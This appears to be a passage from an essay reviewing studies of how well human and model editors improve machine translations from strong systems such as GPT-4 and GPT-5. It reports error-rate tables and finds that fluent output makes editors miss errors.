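Automatic scorers may also be unfair to human work. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had professionals edit machine translations into Italian and Dutch, and other professionals then rated the texts before and after. For biomedical texts, the raters saw large improvements where one of the two scorers that Xu and colleagues had used found none. (The translation system was an older one and the texts were hard for it, so the improvements themselves aren't surprising.)

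Human experts have since judged human translations similarly. At WMT, an annual translation competition, they mark the errors in the systems' translations and in a human one, without treating the human version as the standard. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024, when it came eighth out of 15 for English to Spanish. A low rank can reflect a poor translator as well as a good system, because the quality of the human translations varies a great deal. In the remaining pair from 2022 and 2023, the human translation came twelfth out of 16.

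### Editing a system that translates better

Those rankings don't show whether a translator can still improve the system's text. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) come closest to a fair test. They commissioned new professional translations of texts from the 2023 competition, then had other linguists edit both those translations and the top-ranked systems' output. A language model also edited each set. Expert raters then marked the errors in every version. The table shows the average error score per segment, where lower is better.

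| Translation | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| New human translation | 3.79 | 2.05 |
| Human translation, edited by a person | 3.53 | 1.91 |
| Human translation, edited by a model | 2.76 | 1.82 |
| Best system | 3.30 | 2.22 |
| Best system, edited by a person | 2.98 | 1.87 |
| Best system, edited by a model | 3.36 | 1.94 |

In English–German, the best system was GPT-4, which made fewer errors than the new human translation. People still improved GPT-4's translation, and the edited version was significantly better than the new human translation. This is evidence against the assumption that the best quality people can reach by editing is the same as the best they can reach by writing their own.

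This evidence isn't conclusive, because the people who edited were not the people who translated. The competition's own human translation of the same German texts scored 2.80, better than the edited GPT-4 version, so some professionals could translate that well unaided, and the editors may have been among them. In Chinese–English, the human translations were already slightly better than the system's unedited ones. The systems also date from 2023, and an editor who could improve GPT-4's translations may be able to improve a 2026 model's much less.

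The editors were better at fixing small errors than serious ones. Their edits to GPT-4's translations raised the share of error-free segments from 33.5% to 45.7%, but lowered the share of badly flawed segments only from 26.5% to 23.3%, and made some segments worse.

Liu and colleagues think people and models help each other because they make different mistakes. Human editors changed 68% of GPT-4's segments but only 35% of the human translator's, perhaps because a machine's errors are less familiar and so easier to notice. The editing model showed the opposite pattern in English–German. It greatly improved the human translation but didn't improve GPT-4's. If they are right, a weaker editor can stay useful for longer when its weaknesses differ from those of the system it edits, like the supervisor in the example with 20 word choices.

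### Fixes, preferences and new errors

An average score can't distinguish an editor who changes nothing from one who fixes ten errors and introduces ten others. It also can't identify edits that replace one good phrase with another. To detect either case, someone has to judge the edits one at a time.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups edit 24 scientific abstracts that three commercial systems had translated from English into French. One group were researchers in language technology, the subject of the abstracts, and were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers. The other group were translators, linguists and translation students.

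| Result | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error fixed | 255 | 194 |
| Error changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Error left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct text changed and still correct | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The researchers and the translators both fixed more than seven errors for each one they introduced. On a scale where a perfect translation scores 100, the machine translations averaged 62, compared with 87 after the researchers' edits and 78 after the translators'. On a larger set of texts, an automatic metric rose by less than one point for either group. The researchers presumably did better because they knew the right technical terms, private knowledge that a stronger translation system might still lack. But these systems made many errors, and nobody scored what the editors could have written from scratch.

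About a quarter of the researchers' changes replaced correct text with other correct text. A preference pair made from such an edit trains the model to prefer the new wording, though an expert would accept either. This is useful if the text is for the editor, but otherwise the model learns one editor's habits.

Editors struggled much more with a stronger system. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, asked 12 translation students to edit GPT-5's French translation of a newspaper editorial. Six edited a version produced by a plain translation request, and six edited one produced by a prompt that also asked for varied, natural French. Two experienced translators had found 31 errors in the plain version and 24 in the more natural one. The students missed 49% of the errors in the plain version and correctly fixed 31%. In the more natural version, they missed 71% and correctly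 fixed 15%.

The study's category of negative edits combines missed errors, failed repairs and new errors. If each original error counts once, the totals imply that the students fixed about 57 errors and introduced about 35 across the six plain copies, and fixed about 22 and introduced about 12 across the natural copies. Both ratios are under two to one, far worse than for the scientific abstracts. One editorial isn't enough to tell how much of that gap is due to GPT-5 and how much to the students' inexperience. The students also improved some text that had no marked error, so they may still have improved the editorial overall, but nobody scored the whole text before and after.

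It is not always clear whether an edit is an improvement or only a preference. In the plain copies, one annotator counted 37 edits as unnecessary and the other counted 57, because they disagreed about which changes made the text better, worse or merely different.

Many of the missed errors would have been easy to fix. In one sentence about a war that had horrified European populations, the more natural version left out "European", and three of the six students didn't put it back. They could have written the word, but the fluent text seems to have made them less likely to check it against the original.

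Experienced professionals miss errors in the same way. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) planted serious errors, such as a reversed negation, in machine translations from English into Dutch. Eight professional translators fixed only 62.5% of them when editing without help, but at least 84% when the software highlighted them. So an editor can stop being useful well before the work is as good as what they could write themselves, because they no longer notice the faults. Asking people to compare translations instead wouldn't necessarily solve this, since a judge who overlooks a missing "not" may also choose the wrong one.

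Findings about translation may not apply to other kinds of editing. A translator can check every sentence against the original, but the editor of an essay has nothing comparable, and a programmer can often test a change by running the code. Counting the errors in a draft also misses edits that add information, such as the test results added to doctors' notes in Jeong and colleagues' study.
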